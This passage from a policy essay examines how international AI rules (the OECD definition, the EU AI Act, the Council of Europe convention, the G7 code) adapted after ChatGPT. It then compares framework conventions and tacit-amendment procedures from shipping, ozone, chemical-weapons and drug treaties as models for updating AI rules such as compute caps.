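| Council of Europe convention | Treaty, not in force | 2022–24 | OECD's new definition, a clause on generated content | 17 (adoption) |
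| EU AI Act | EU law | 2021–24 | A new chapter on general-purpose models | 12 (agreed), 32 (applied) |
| G7 Hiroshima code | Soft law | 2023 | An entirely new text | 11 |

### A definition that assumed human goals

The OECD took a year to write its AI principles. In May 2018 one of its committees decided to set up a group of more than 50 experts, which met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early predecessor of ChatGPT, that February. Ministers adopted the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* on 22 May 2019. It contains five principles for everyone who builds or runs AI systems, on matters such as transparency and safety, and five recommendations for governments.

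The experts had defined an AI system as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". ChatGPT raised doubts about two parts of this definition. As the OECD explained when it changed the wording, nobody explicitly programs the objectives of a large language model like ChatGPT. The model acquires them partly by imitating human text and partly from people's feedback on its answers. It was also unclear whether a poem written by ChatGPT counted as a prediction, a recommendation or a decision.

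The new definition covers systems with "explicit or implicit objectives" and adds "content" to the list of outputs. It also mentions that some systems keep adapting after deployment. It closed a fairly small gap, since the OECD acknowledges in its explanation that content is technically a subset of predictions, recommendations and decisions. A government could have made a good case for applying the 2019 definition to ChatGPT.

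Once the OECD had a draft, it moved quickly. The committee approved the new wording on 16 October 2023, and the OECD's Council adopted it 23 days later, on 8 November. Member countries had revised the definition ahead of a wider review because the EU, Japan and others were writing rules and the OECD wanted them to use the same definition. In its review of the principles, the OECD (2024) reported that both the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention had adopted the new definition. Because the principles are soft law, the OECD could correct the wording in time for these two binding texts to use it.

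Those texts copy the OECD's definition, however. If the OECD changes it again, the EU law will keep the old wording until the EU passes an amending law, and the convention will keep it until the parties agree on an amendment.

The OECD revised the principles themselves on 3 May 2024. The date is weak evidence of how long such a revision takes, because in 2019 the Council had already asked for a review within five years. The revision added wording on disinformation, on uses that a system's makers did not intend, and on ensuring that humans can safely override, repair or shut down a system that misbehaves. It also added a reference to environmental sustainability, which had become more important since 2019 for reasons that go well beyond chatbots. The revision kept all ten principles and recommendations, some with longer headings.

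### UNESCO's refusal to define AI

UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, avoided the OECD's problem by declining to define AI. Its *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which member states adopted in November 2021, explained that any single definition would need to change as the technology developed. It described AI systems loosely, as systems that process data in a way that resembles intelligent behaviour, and ChatGPT easily fits that description. The Recommendation also asked governments to protect freedom of expression where companies use AI for "automated content generation", a year before most people had tried it.

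UNESCO therefore had no wording in the Recommendation to correct. In September 2023 it issued separate guidance on generative AI in education and research, which suggested, among other things, a minimum age of 13 for using such tools in the classroom. A school could not have worked out an age limit from the Recommendation's broad principles. The separate guidance let UNESCO add this kind of detail without asking its member states to revise the text.

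### The EU's list of risky uses

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted AI systems mainly by their intended use. It banned a few practices, such as social scoring by public authorities, and listed high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants and assessing creditworthiness. Whoever put a high-risk system on the market would have to check its training data, document how it worked and arrange for human oversight. Most other systems would face few duties, although people using a chatbot would have to be told it was a machine, and anyone publishing a deepfake would have to label it.

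The list worked only for systems with an intended purpose, and a general-purpose model has no single intended purpose. Suppose a small firm builds a tool for screening job applicants on top of an OpenAI model. Under the original proposal, the firm would have been responsible for the quality of training data it had never seen. OpenAI had the data, but it might have had none of the duties for high-risk systems because it did not sell the model for recruitment.

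The EU's governments had noticed this problem before ChatGPT made it urgent, and they began drafting special provisions for general-purpose AI in late 2021. On 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release, they agreed on a negotiating position that would have extended some high-risk duties to general-purpose systems and left the details to the Commission. The European Parliament went further in June 2023, proposing duties for every developer of a "foundation model", whatever its customers used the model for. In November, France, Germany and Italy objected to binding duties on the models themselves and suggested codes of conduct instead. Negotiators reached a compromise on 9 December 2023, a little over a year after ChatGPT's release.

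The final Act has a separate chapter for models that display "significant generality". Their developers must document them, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act identifies the most powerful of these models partly by a compute threshold, which the Commission can change. Their developers must also test for serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The negotiators dropped an annex that listed the techniques counting as AI and used the OECD's definition instead.

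The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its chapter on general-purpose models began to apply a year later, 32 months after ChatGPT's release. The Act as adopted delayed fines for the developers of these models by another year. A company that launched such a model in Europe in early 2023 therefore had no duties under the chapter for well over two years.

The Act's list of high-risk uses remained in place. Screening job applicants with AI is still on it, whether the tool contains a specialised program or a chatbot. But the list did not cover the companies whose decisions affect every use at once, so legislators had to add a second set of duties. A separate problem is that the technical standards meant to explain the high-risk duties are late.

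The EU could add the new chapter fairly easily because it had not yet adopted the Act. ChatGPT came out 19 months after the Commission's proposal. If legislators had adopted the Act by mid-2022, covering the models would have required another law, with a new Commission proposal and new votes in Parliament and among governments. Slow drafting delayed the Act but kept it from being outdated when it was adopted. Its content could become outdated only in the 20 months between the compromise and the date the chapter applied. Developers started selling reasoning models in that period, but a duty to document and test a model suits those equally well.

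### The convention's two years of talks and its long wait

The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI and human rights also benefited from being unfinished when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Talks began in 2022, and TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence* reports that the Council's 46 members, the EU and 11 other states, including the United States, worked on the text for two years. The draft that the Council of Europe (2023) published in December, more than a year after ChatGPT's release, still needed a third and final reading. Ministers adopted the convention in May 2024.

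Negotiators could therefore take generative AI into account during the talks. They adopted the OECD's new definition and required parties to have transparency measures that include identifying AI-generated content. Under the convention's main duty, which is much broader, parties must make sure that what people do with AI systems, from design to retirement, is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. That duty does not depend on how a model works, so the negotiators did not need anything like the EU's extra chapter.

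The convention has still not entered into force. As of 23 October 2026, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 20 states and the EU as signatories. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026. The European Parliament had approved ratification by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to Sud.ua's *Європа вводить обов’язкові правила для державних органів щодо штучного інтелекту*.

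Five signatories must ratify the convention, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. It then enters into force on the first day of the month after a further three months have passed, according to LexBlog. The EU counts towards the five but not the three, because it is not a member state. None of the EU's 27 members has signed separately, so the three will probably have to come from countries such as Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. If four more signatories, including three member states, ratified in mid-December 2026, the convention would enter into force on 1 April 2027.

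By October 2026 the wait since adoption had reached 2.4 years, longer than the median of 1.86 years for the agreements outside intellectual property that KEI compiled, but shorter than the mean. New signatures have also slowed. In *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*, Wahl counted 16 countries and the EU as signatories after the first year, and only four more countries signed in the following 13 months.

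Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) draws on the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh to discuss why governments are hesitating to ratify the convention. He calls it "expressive hard law" because it has the form of a binding treaty but so far works mostly as a signal. A government that signs can already say it supports AI rules based on human rights, without making detailed changes at home. Ratification also requires the usual work of winning domestic approval, and governments may be wary of the Conference of the Parties that enough ratifications would set up. This body would interpret the convention, monitor how countries carry it out and perhaps develop shared expectations that governments would find awkward. None of these reasons is that ChatGPT made the text obsolete.

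### The G7 code

The G7's leaders launched the Hiroshima Process on generative AI at their summit in Japan in May 2023. On 30 October, a little over five months later and 11 months after ChatGPT's release, they published guiding principles and a code of conduct for companies that develop the most advanced AI systems. The leaders built on the OECD's principles but wrote the code for generative AI from the start, so they had no older wording to revise.

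The code lists 11 kinds of action that companies should take. These include testing their models before release (including with outside testers), looking for misuse afterwards, protecting the models from theft and, where technically feasible, using watermarks or similar methods to help people recognise AI-generated content. This is much more specific than the OECD's principle that AI systems should be safe. The leaders planned to update the code as needed.

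Only seven governments and the EU had to agree on the G7 code, and companies did not have to follow it. The G7 took longer to find out what companies were doing about the code than to write it. The voluntary reporting framework did not open until February 2025, 15 months after the code was published. The OECD describes the framework as a way to make companies' risk measures easier to compare.

The code and the EU's chapter on models overlap substantially, including on testing, security and incident reporting. The code came out in October 2023 and the chapter applied from August 2025, so the EU's comparable binding duties came about 21 months later. That is a long delay for frontier AI, but much shorter than the convention's wait so far.

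### Whether the general texts lasted because they ask for little

The most exact parts of the texts changed the most. The OECD replaced its definition of AI before it revised its principles, the EU dropped its list of techniques, and UNESCO, which had avoided defining AI, changed nothing. Someone who accepts the pacing objection could reply that lasting unchanged is no achievement, since a text that requires almost nothing cannot go out of date, and governments would sign it because it requires so little.

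The OECD's experience partly supports this reply. Its 2024 review concluded that the principles were still "fit for purpose overall", but some countries that had endorsed them found it hard to turn their high-level language into practical measures. Several thought the principles could not deal with AI's risks without regulation. One wanted more work on whether the principles affected the risks of frontier systems.

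Even the favourable findings are weak. The OECD was reviewing its own work, and few countries responded. Of the 46 that had endorsed the principles, only 17 answered its question about the opportunities of generative AI, and seven answered the one about its risks. The review also cites more than 1,000 AI policy initiatives in 70 jurisdictions as a sign that governments are committed to the principles. Many of those governments would have written an AI strategy anyway, and the count does not show whether any company changed its behaviour.

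The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how little a durable principle can do. The OECD's definition plainly covers the agents OpenAI was testing, and its safety principle, that AI systems should not pose unreasonable security risks even in adverse conditions, plainly covers what went wrong. Neither needed updating, but the Recommendation only "calls on" companies to follow the principle, so nobody broke a legal duty under it.

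The convention is formally binding, but its negotiators weakened it in other ways. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, says its flexible, technology-neutral wording makes it more robust, but expects exemptions for national security and most private companies to limit its effect. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, points out that the setting of the talks influenced how the convention treats public authorities and private actors. The convention also largely leaves out research on unreleased systems, where some of the dangers of frontier AI arise.

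For private companies, each party chooses between applying the convention's own principles and obligations and taking "other appropriate measures" that fit its purpose. Norway has declared that it will apply the principles and obligations, and Ukraine chose other measures. The EU will meet its duty regarding companies mainly by applying the AI Act. An AI developer in Paris will therefore find its duties in the Act, including the chapter that the EU had to add after 2021. The convention's text could stay general partly because a more detailed law set out what companies must do.

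Generally worded rules can still be enforced against new technology. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which dates from 2016, contains no rules about language models, but it requires anyone who processes personal data to have a legal basis and to tell people about the processing. On 30 March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, Italy's data protection authority relied on such duties to order OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it on 28 April, after publishing more information about its use of data, giving Europeans a way to object to training on their data, and adding an age check.

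This was faster than any of the changes in the table, and the duty was general and binding. European regulators still argued afterward about when a company may train a model on personal data from the internet. But the Italian authority could decide what a broad rule meant for a new product, and OpenAI had a strong commercial reason to comply.

The Conference of the Parties would interpret the Council of Europe's convention. According to Portfolio, it would not be a court and could not impose sanctions, so a party that read the convention generously in favour of its own companies would face little more than criticism.

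## A general treaty first, detailed protocols later

Governments can start with a general treaty, called a framework convention, and plan to add the details later in protocols, which are further treaties attached to it. States have used this design for the ozone layer, climate change, biodiversity and tobacco, and several researchers have proposed it for AI.

Villalobos and Maas write in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* that a framework convention normally has three kinds of clause. Some state the overall aims. Others set broad duties that are vague but binding, such as developing policies on the problem. The rest create institutions, usually a secretariat and a conference of the parties, where member states meet regularly and can negotiate protocols. In most cases, only states that have joined the convention can join a protocol.

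Starting with a general treaty and leaving the details to later protocols speeds up the first agreement because governments can postpone the questions that divide them. It also gives them a permanent place to negotiate, so supporters of a new rule do not have to create a forum first. But a protocol is itself a treaty and normally needs its own ratifications before it enters into force. Any number in the protocol can become outdated during that wait, just as it could in a stand-alone treaty.

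### Ozone, climate and tobacco

The time from the first general treaty to a specific protocol in force has varied a great deal.

| Subject | Convention adopted | Convention in force | Protocol adopted | Protocol in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone layer (Vienna, Montreal) | March 1985 | September 1988 | September 1987 | January 1989 |
| Climate (UN convention, Kyoto) | May 1992 | March 1994 | December 1997 | February 2005 |
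| Tobacco (WHO convention, illicit trade) | May 2003 | February 2005 | November 2012 | September 2018 |

The whole process took under four years for ozone, almost 13 for climate and more than 15 for tobacco.

In 1985 governments could not agree on limits for chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main chemicals damaging the ozone layer, so the Vienna Convention dealt mostly with research and sharing information. Governments adopted limits two and a half years later in the Montreal Protocol, a year before the convention was in force. Negotiators can therefore start on a protocol before the general treaty takes effect.

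The Montreal and Kyoto protocols had similar conditions for entry into force. Montreal needed ratification by 11 parties that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controlled. Kyoto needed ratification by 55 parties, including industrialised countries responsible for 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. Montreal met its condition in just over a year, with the support of the United States, a leading CFC producer. The United States rejected Kyoto in 2001, which left the protocol dependent on Russia, and Russia did not ratify until November 2004. Both protocols followed a general treaty, so the two-step design cannot explain why Kyoto took almost six years longer to enter into force.

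The ozone negotiators also had some luck. In May 1985, two months after states adopted the Vienna Convention, British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Few companies made CFCs, and by the time of the Montreal talks some of them expected they could sell substitutes.

The tobacco case looks slower than it was, because the first treaty already contained some specific duties. For example, it required each party to put health warnings on at least 30 per cent of the main surfaces of cigarette packs within three years. Governments could regulate ordinary sales without waiting for the protocol, which deals with smuggling and other illegal trade.

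Biodiversity treaties fit the slower pattern. Villalobos and Maas note that the Cartagena Protocol, on genetically modified organisms, entered into force ten years after its parent convention, and the Nagoya Protocol, on sharing the benefits of genetic resources, did so 21 years after it.

### The pandemic agreement's missing annex

The World Health Organization's Pandemic Agreement shows how postponing the hardest question can delay the easier ones too. WHO's members decided in December 2021 to negotiate it, and the World Health Assembly adopted it on 20 May 2025. *The Pandemic Agreement is Adopted* (Greenup and Morich, 2025) explains that one article sets out only the principles of a system for sharing dangerous pathogens and the vaccines, tests and treatments that companies develop from them. An annex is supposed to settle who must share what.

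Under the resolution that adopted the agreement (WHO, 2025), states cannot sign it until the Assembly has adopted the annex. After that, 60 of them must ratify the agreement before it enters into force. The negotiators missed their May 2026 deadline for the annex and asked for up to another year (Africa Global Village, *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*, 2026). Their ninth meeting ended on 13 November 2026 without a final text. They have planned three more rounds between January and March 2027 and still hope to finish in time for the Assembly that May (Boursorama, *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies*, 2026). Even if they succeed, states will have waited almost five and a half years from the decision to negotiate before they can sign.

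The dispute is about more than technical detail. Rich countries want companies and researchers to have anonymous access to the genetic sequences of pathogens, according to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*. Nobody could then tell which companies had used the data, so developing countries would have to share it without any guarantee of receiving the resulting vaccines. In September 2026 delegates were still discussing which pathogens the system should cover and which laboratories and databases should take part. Ramakrishnan (2026) reports in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* that some delegations saw no reason to rush such basic choices.

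Delaying signature until the annex is agreed gives developing countries some protection. Without that condition, rich countries could have joined the general agreement, benefited from its duties on surveillance and prevention, and then refused to share vaccines. But the delay also means that none of the agreement's duties can bind anyone yet, including those governments had already agreed on. The resolution asks states to take the relevant measures voluntarily if a pandemic begins before the duties become binding.

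### The case for a framework convention on AI

Villalobos and Maas of the Institute for Law & AI think a framework convention may be the most practical option for AI, partly because separate treaties could divide the world. The United States and its allies might write a treaty on model safety while China and a group of developing countries write a rival one on sharing AI's benefits. A single convention could contain general promises on both subjects and leave the details to protocols.

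They also argue that governments know too little about future AI systems to write good detailed rules now. A narrow treaty could lock in early mistakes for decades because large treaties are hard to amend. Under a convention, states could wait for better evidence before choosing specific limits, while the conference of the parties gradually clarified the general duties. This is a good answer to the complaint that rules are outdated by the time they arrive, but it wouldn't make them arrive sooner.

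Villalobos and Maas acknowledge several objections to their proposal. Many governments do no more than the minimum that vague duties require. The protocols may take years, and some states may join the convention but refuse to join the protocols. They cite the legal scholar Nele Matz-Lück, who points out that states often choose a framework convention because they are deadlocked, so they will probably struggle to agree on the protocols as well. The convention might also give the false impression that governments had dealt with the problem, and draw attention away from better solutions. AI's dangers may be more immediate than those of climate change, and the damage harder to repair.

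They therefore recommend a hybrid. The convention would cover most international AI issues but include specific duties wherever states already agree. An international body would start checking compliance immediately. The convention would also list protocols that the parties must negotiate, perhaps by set dates, and reward members with access to markets or AI technology.

The 1989 Basel Convention on hazardous waste set detailed rules for moving waste between countries but left liability for damage to a later protocol. States adopted that protocol in 1999, but it had still not entered into force in 2024. A hybrid treaty like this secures the rules in its main text, but rules left to a protocol may never take effect.

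Villalobos and Maas are less convincing about where states already agree. They cite UN resolutions in which governments supported "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, and a growing view that some kinds of AI should be off limits. They suggest banning highly advanced systems that can plan over long periods, might be misaligned (pursuing aims their developers did not intend) or would be easy to misuse. Supporting trustworthy AI does not commit a government to any of these bans. A ban on long-range planning could cover AI agents that companies already sell. That ban would be among the most disputed parts of the treaty, so under the hybrid approach it belongs in a protocol.

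The proposed deadlines may not help much either, because states can fulfil a duty to negotiate without reaching an agreement. The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires its parties to pursue negotiations on nuclear disarmament in good faith, but the five nuclear-armed states it recognises have never concluded a disarmament treaty together.

Economic rewards look more promising. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside it, which gave them a reason to join. For AI, the equivalent might be access to advanced chips. But this works only on countries that need something from the members. The United States needs less than most, because many of the leading AI companies and chip designers are based there.

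Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose a similar plan in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (2024), but put more emphasis on governments adopting the convention quickly, partly because the world may need to detect or prevent the development of unacceptably dangerous systems. According to Villalobos and Maas, the plan includes a separate protocol on AI's risks to global safety and security. Adopting the convention quickly would not bring that protocol into force.

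### What a permanent forum is worth

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, under which states have been discussing autonomous weapons, is a framework convention. In 1995 its parties adopted a protocol banning lasers designed to blind people, which entered into force in 1998. They adopted the ban before such weapons were widely used, which shows that a permanent forum can produce a rule before a technology spreads.

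The consensus rule has kept the same forum from doing so for autonomous weapons. Campaigners wanted the review conference of November 2026 to give negotiators one year to write a protocol, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate", so the compromise avoided it. The next review conference would normally be five years later.

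An AI convention could avoid part of this problem by letting a large majority adopt protocols. States that voted against a protocol could still decline to ratify it, but they could not stop the others from adopting it.

### Incident reports first, training limits later

Suppose an AI convention requires governments to warn each other within three days about a stolen or uncontrolled model. It also creates a secretariat and a yearly conference of the parties, but leaves a cap on training compute to a later protocol.

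The table compares this plan with the single treaty in the earlier example, which took three years to enter into force. It assumes that states always adopt the first text in year 2 and that the compute needed for the dangerous ability halves every year. The waits after year 2 in the other rows come from the ozone, climate and tobacco treaties.

| Plan | Reporting duty in force | Cap adopted | Cap in force | Cap too high at the start by a factor of |
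|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single treaty | Year 5 | Year 2 | Year 5 | 8 |
| Two steps, ozone pace | Year 5.5 | Year 4.5 | Year 5.8 | 2.5 |
| Two steps, climate pace | Year 3.9 | Year 7.6 | Year 14.8 | 145 |
| Two steps, tobacco pace | Year 3.8 | Year 11.5 | Year 17.3 | 58 |

At the ozone pace, the cap arrives almost ten months later than under the single treaty but fits much better, because negotiators choose the number two and a half years later and ratify it faster. At the other two speeds, it arrives about a decade late and is practically useless. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the two-step plan, since governments would probably need more than two years to agree on a single treaty with a cap.

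Reporting does much better. It could begin in year 4 or 5 even if the protocol failed, and sooner if the convention needed only a few ratifications. The reports might also help negotiators set the cap, by showing how models had caused trouble and how much compute their training had taken. The climate convention worked partly this way, because it required countries to inventory their emissions before Kyoto limited them. However, the drafters would have to define a reportable incident quite precisely, because a duty to report "serious" incidents would let each government decide that its own companies' accidents were not serious.

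The two-step plan also makes it easier for a government to accept the reporting but refuse the cap. The United States ratified the climate convention in 1992 but never ratified the Kyoto Protocol. If it did the same with AI, the AI protocol would not apply to the country with by far the most AI computing power.

Negotiators could prevent this by copying the pandemic agreement and opening the convention for signature only once the cap was ready. But the reporting duty would then have to wait for the cap. Countries with little computing power might demand a similar condition for an annex on sharing AI's benefits, which could also delay reporting. If incident reports are valuable on their own, states should let them start before the cap or the annex is ready.

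Even a protocol that every important country ratified quickly would soon need revision. At the pace of the ozone agreements, the cap would be 2.5 times too high on its first day and five times too high a year later. A second protocol would have to be ratified too, so the parties would need a way to change the cap without new ratifications, as the Montreal Protocol's parties can do with its limits.

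## Changing treaty rules without a new ratification

Treaties on shipping, ozone, chemical weapons and drugs let their members change some rules without each government ratifying the change. Governments agree to the procedure for these changes when they join. The procedure covers only part of each treaty, usually a technical annex, a list of substances or a table of limits.

### Shipping

The 1960 International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) set rules on matters such as ship construction, lifeboats and radios. An amendment entered into force 12 months after two-thirds of the member governments had accepted it, according to the convention's text in i-law's *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions*. Governments adopted six sets of amendments between 1966 and 1973. None of the six ever received enough acceptances, according to *Conventions*, a guide from the International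 Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency. The number of acceptances required also rose as more countries joined, so amending a convention usually took more acceptances than bringing it into force had.

Governments eventually put all six sets of changes into a new convention, which they adopted in 1974 and which entered into force in May 1980. By then, the 1966 changes had waited more than 13 years to take effect.

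Under the 1974 convention, a government that does nothing accepts the change. IMO calls this tacit acceptance. Article VIII, which i-law reproduces, sets out the steps:

1. A member government proposes an amendment, and IMO circulates it at least six months before its safety committee considers it.
2. The committee adopts it by a two-thirds majority of the member governments present and voting. At least a third of all members must be there.
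3. Governments then have two years to object, or a different period of at least one year if the same majority chooses one.
4. The amendment fails if more than a third of governments object, or if the objectors' merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage.
5. Otherwise it takes effect six months later for every member except those that objected.

The shortest route therefore takes 24 months, 18 of them after the vote. IMO reports that amendments generally enter into force within 18 to 24 months, which is close to the 22-month median for new treaties outside intellectual property in KEI's list. Tacit acceptance gives shipping a known date for new rules to take effect and binds governments that don't reply, but it isn't especially fast.

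Governments often choose to go slower still. Four sets of amendments adopted between May 2016 and May 2018 all took effect on 1 January 2020, more than three and a half years after the first was adopted. Shipowners need time to order equipment and redesign ships. Amendments about a ship's structure also normally apply only to ships built after the amendments take effect. An AI rule with a similar clause would not cover existing models, including any that had prompted the change.

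Tacit acceptance does not apply to changes to the convention's articles or to the first chapter of its annex. These changes still need explicit acceptance by two-thirds of the members, and they bind only the governments that accept them.

MARPOL, IMO's main pollution treaty, works in much the same way but allows a shorter objection period of ten months. Amendments enter into force six months after that period ends, so the process takes at least 16 months from the vote. In spring 2026 IMO's environment committee used this procedure to limit air pollution from ships in the North-East Atlantic. inforMARE's *The vote on the IMO's Net-Zero Framework is postponed again* (2026) gives the entry-into-force date as 1 September 2027, 16 months after the meeting ended. The limits start to apply a year later.

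### Ozone

The parties to the Montreal Protocol can change its control levels and dates through an adjustment, and no party can opt out once it is adopted. Under Article 2(9), the secretariat must send the parties any proposed adjustment at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. The parties must try to reach consensus and may vote only as a last resort.

A vote to adjust the rules needs the support of two-thirds of the parties present and voting. Originally, those supporters also had to account for at least half of all parties' consumption of the controlled chemicals, which gave large consumers more weight. The amendment text from UNEP, the UN's environment programme, shows that governments later replaced the consumption condition with a double majority, which requires a majority of developing countries and a majority of the remaining parties.

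The adjustment then binds every party, including those that voted against it, normally six months after the UN notifies them. A government that cannot accept the change would have to leave the protocol.

Parties have used this power to make very large changes. The 1987 protocol required industrialised countries to halve their use of CFCs by the late 1990s. An adjustment adopted in London in 1990 required them to stop by 2000, and a 1992 adjustment moved the deadline to 1996. The London adjustment took just over eight months to enter into force, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). Most of the adjustments that the parties adopted on 7 December 1995 took effect about eight months later, on 5 August 1996. The dates in the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996) imply that about two of those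 months passed before the UN sent its notice.

Adding a new substance takes an amendment, which governments must ratify. The London meeting adopted an adjustment and an amendment on the same day, which makes them unusually easy to compare. The adjustment tightened the limits on chemicals already in the protocol, and the amendment added others, such as carbon tetrachloride. The amendment needed 20 ratifications and entered into force in August 1992, more than 25 months after adoption. It took three times as long as the adjustment, although the same governments had adopted both, and at first it bound only those that had ratified it.

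### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, forbids the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon. It also lists, in three schedules, chemicals that members must declare and open to inspection. Members may keep only small amounts of the chemicals on Schedule 1, the strictest list, for purposes such as medical research and protection.

On 4 March 2018, attackers in the English city of Salisbury poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter with a nerve agent from the Novichok group. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and Russia denied it. Novichoks were not on Schedule 1, but the general ban already made using one illegal. Listing them would add the duties to declare them and accept inspections.

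Any member of the convention can propose a change to the schedules. The 41-member Executive Council then has 90 days to recommend accepting or rejecting it. If the Council recommends acceptance and no member of the convention objects within another 90 days, the change passes without a vote. A single objection sends it to the yearly conference of all members, which tries to reach consensus but can decide by a two-thirds majority. An approved change binds all members and normally takes effect 180 days after they receive notice of the approval.

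Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding two families of Novichoks on 16 October 2018, seven months after the attack. The Council recommended their proposal on 14 January 2019. Russia, which had made its own proposal, objected. After Russia revised its text, the conference adopted both proposals by consensus on 27 November, and the new entries took effect on 7 June 2020.

The listing took effect 27 months after the attack and almost 20 months after the first proposal. If nobody had objected, it would have taken effect about eight months earlier, around October 2019. Russia could not have blocked the listing indefinitely, because two-thirds of the conference could have outvoted it.

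Most of the delay came before any government started the procedure, so the procedure's speed could not prevent it. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked on the Soviet programme, revealed it publicly in 1992, before governments had signed the convention. They could have proposed listing Novichoks at any time after 1997, but none used the procedure for 21 years, and the eventual listing was the first change ever made to the schedules. Some governments were reluctant to draw attention to the chemistry, and governments could be reluctant to publish a list of dangerous AI abilities for the same reason.

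### Drugs

Drug control is the closest precedent for regulating fast innovation. Chemists can often change a banned drug's molecule slightly so that the new drug has a similar effect but isn't covered by the ban. The UN calls such drugs new psychoactive substances.

Two treaties, from 1961 and 1971, list controlled drugs. The process for changing these lists starts when a government or WHO notifies the UN Secretary-General about a substance. A WHO expert committee, which normally meets once a year, assesses how harmful and addictive it is. The 53-member UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs then votes on WHO's recommendation, usually in March.

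The Commission can decide by a simple majority under the 1961 treaty, but needs two-thirds of its members under the 1971 treaty. Its decision also binds the many parties without a seat on the Commission. Under the 1961 treaty, the decision takes effect for each party when that party receives the notice. Under the 1971 treaty, it takes full effect after 180 days, although a party can claim exceptional circumstances and apply weaker controls.

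The legal wait after the vote is therefore short or absent, yet the lists have not kept up with new substances. This table compares the Commission's decisions with the UN Office on Drugs and Crime's count of substances that countries reported for the first time.

| Year | New substances reported | Substances added to the lists |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 77 | 12 |
| 2021 | 87 | 8 |
| 2022 | 44 | 3 |

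Over the three years, countries reported about nine new substances for each one the Commission listed. Most of the substances it listed had appeared in earlier years.

This ratio makes the system look worse than it is. Many new drugs disappear after a few months, and WHO concentrates on those that do the most harm. Listing all 208 would have wasted much of the Commission's effort. But sellers also respond to the lists. From 2021 to 2025, the Commission made ten separate decisions about variations on one molecule. It listed isotonitazene, a very strong synthetic opioid, in 2021 and its close relative metonitazene in 2022, then added three more drugs from the same family in 2023, one in 2024 and four in 2025.

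The Novichok entries avoided some of this trouble because they described whole families of chemicals. In 2019 China likewise controlled all fentanyl-related substances as a class under its national law. Broad entries are riskier for drugs because a family may include useful medicines, whereas few people have a legitimate need for chemicals related to Novichok. Still, the comparison suggests that the breadth of each entry matters at least as much as the speed of the vote.

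### Preparation and legal waiting time

The table separates the time that the law requires from the time that governments spent preparing. All figures are in months.

| Change | Actual preparation before the vote | Minimum legal notice before the vote | Legal wait after the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air pollution limits in the North-East Atlantic, 2026 | 13, from the committee's first approval | 6 | 16 |
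| Earlier end to CFCs, 1990 | 14, from a political declaration in Helsinki | 6 | 6 |
| Novichok listing, 2019 | 21, from the Salisbury attack | None fixed | 6 |
| Isotonitazene listing, 2021 | About 20, from the first reports | None fixed | None |

The legal waiting periods for ozone and chemical weapons are defaults that the parties can change. The starting points in the second column are somewhat arbitrary. For example, counting from 1992 for Novichok would give 27 years. Still, in every case except shipping, governments spent longer preparing the change than they legally had to wait afterwards.

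The wait for ratification left the invented compute cap eight times too high when it took effect. With the same yearly halving, the cap would be 2.5 times too high after a 16-month wait and 1.4 times too high after a six-month wait. If governments had to settle the number before a six-month notice period began, those factors would rise to 3.6 and 2. These are large improvements on eight, but they assume that governments agree on the new number the first time they vote.

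### The Net-Zero Framework

IMO's attempt to price ships' greenhouse gas emissions shows what happens when states do not agree. Under the Net-Zero Framework, ships over 5,000 gross tonnage would have to lower the emissions from each unit of energy they use. Those that missed the targets would have to buy credits from cleaner ships or pay into a fund, which would reward clean ships and help developing countries. The framework would amend MARPOL's annex on air pollution, so tacit acceptance was available.

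The framework moved quickly at first. IMO's environment committee approved the text in April 2025 by 63 votes to 16 (Shipping Australia, 2025), and IMO expected to adopt it that October and bring it into force in 2027 (IMO, 2025). But many countries had abstained and the United States had stayed away, the shipowners' association BIMCO noted in *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025).

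Before the October meeting, the United States threatened supporters with trade and port restrictions, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *Net Zero Framework for International Shipping Postponed for One Year* (2025). At the meeting, opponents questioned the procedure as well as the content. Many states backed a proposal to require explicit acceptance instead of tacit acceptance, which had been the norm for some 50 years. BIMCO explains that the text contained fixed dates starting shortly after the 16-month wait. Under explicit acceptance, the start dates for some duties could have passed before those duties became law.

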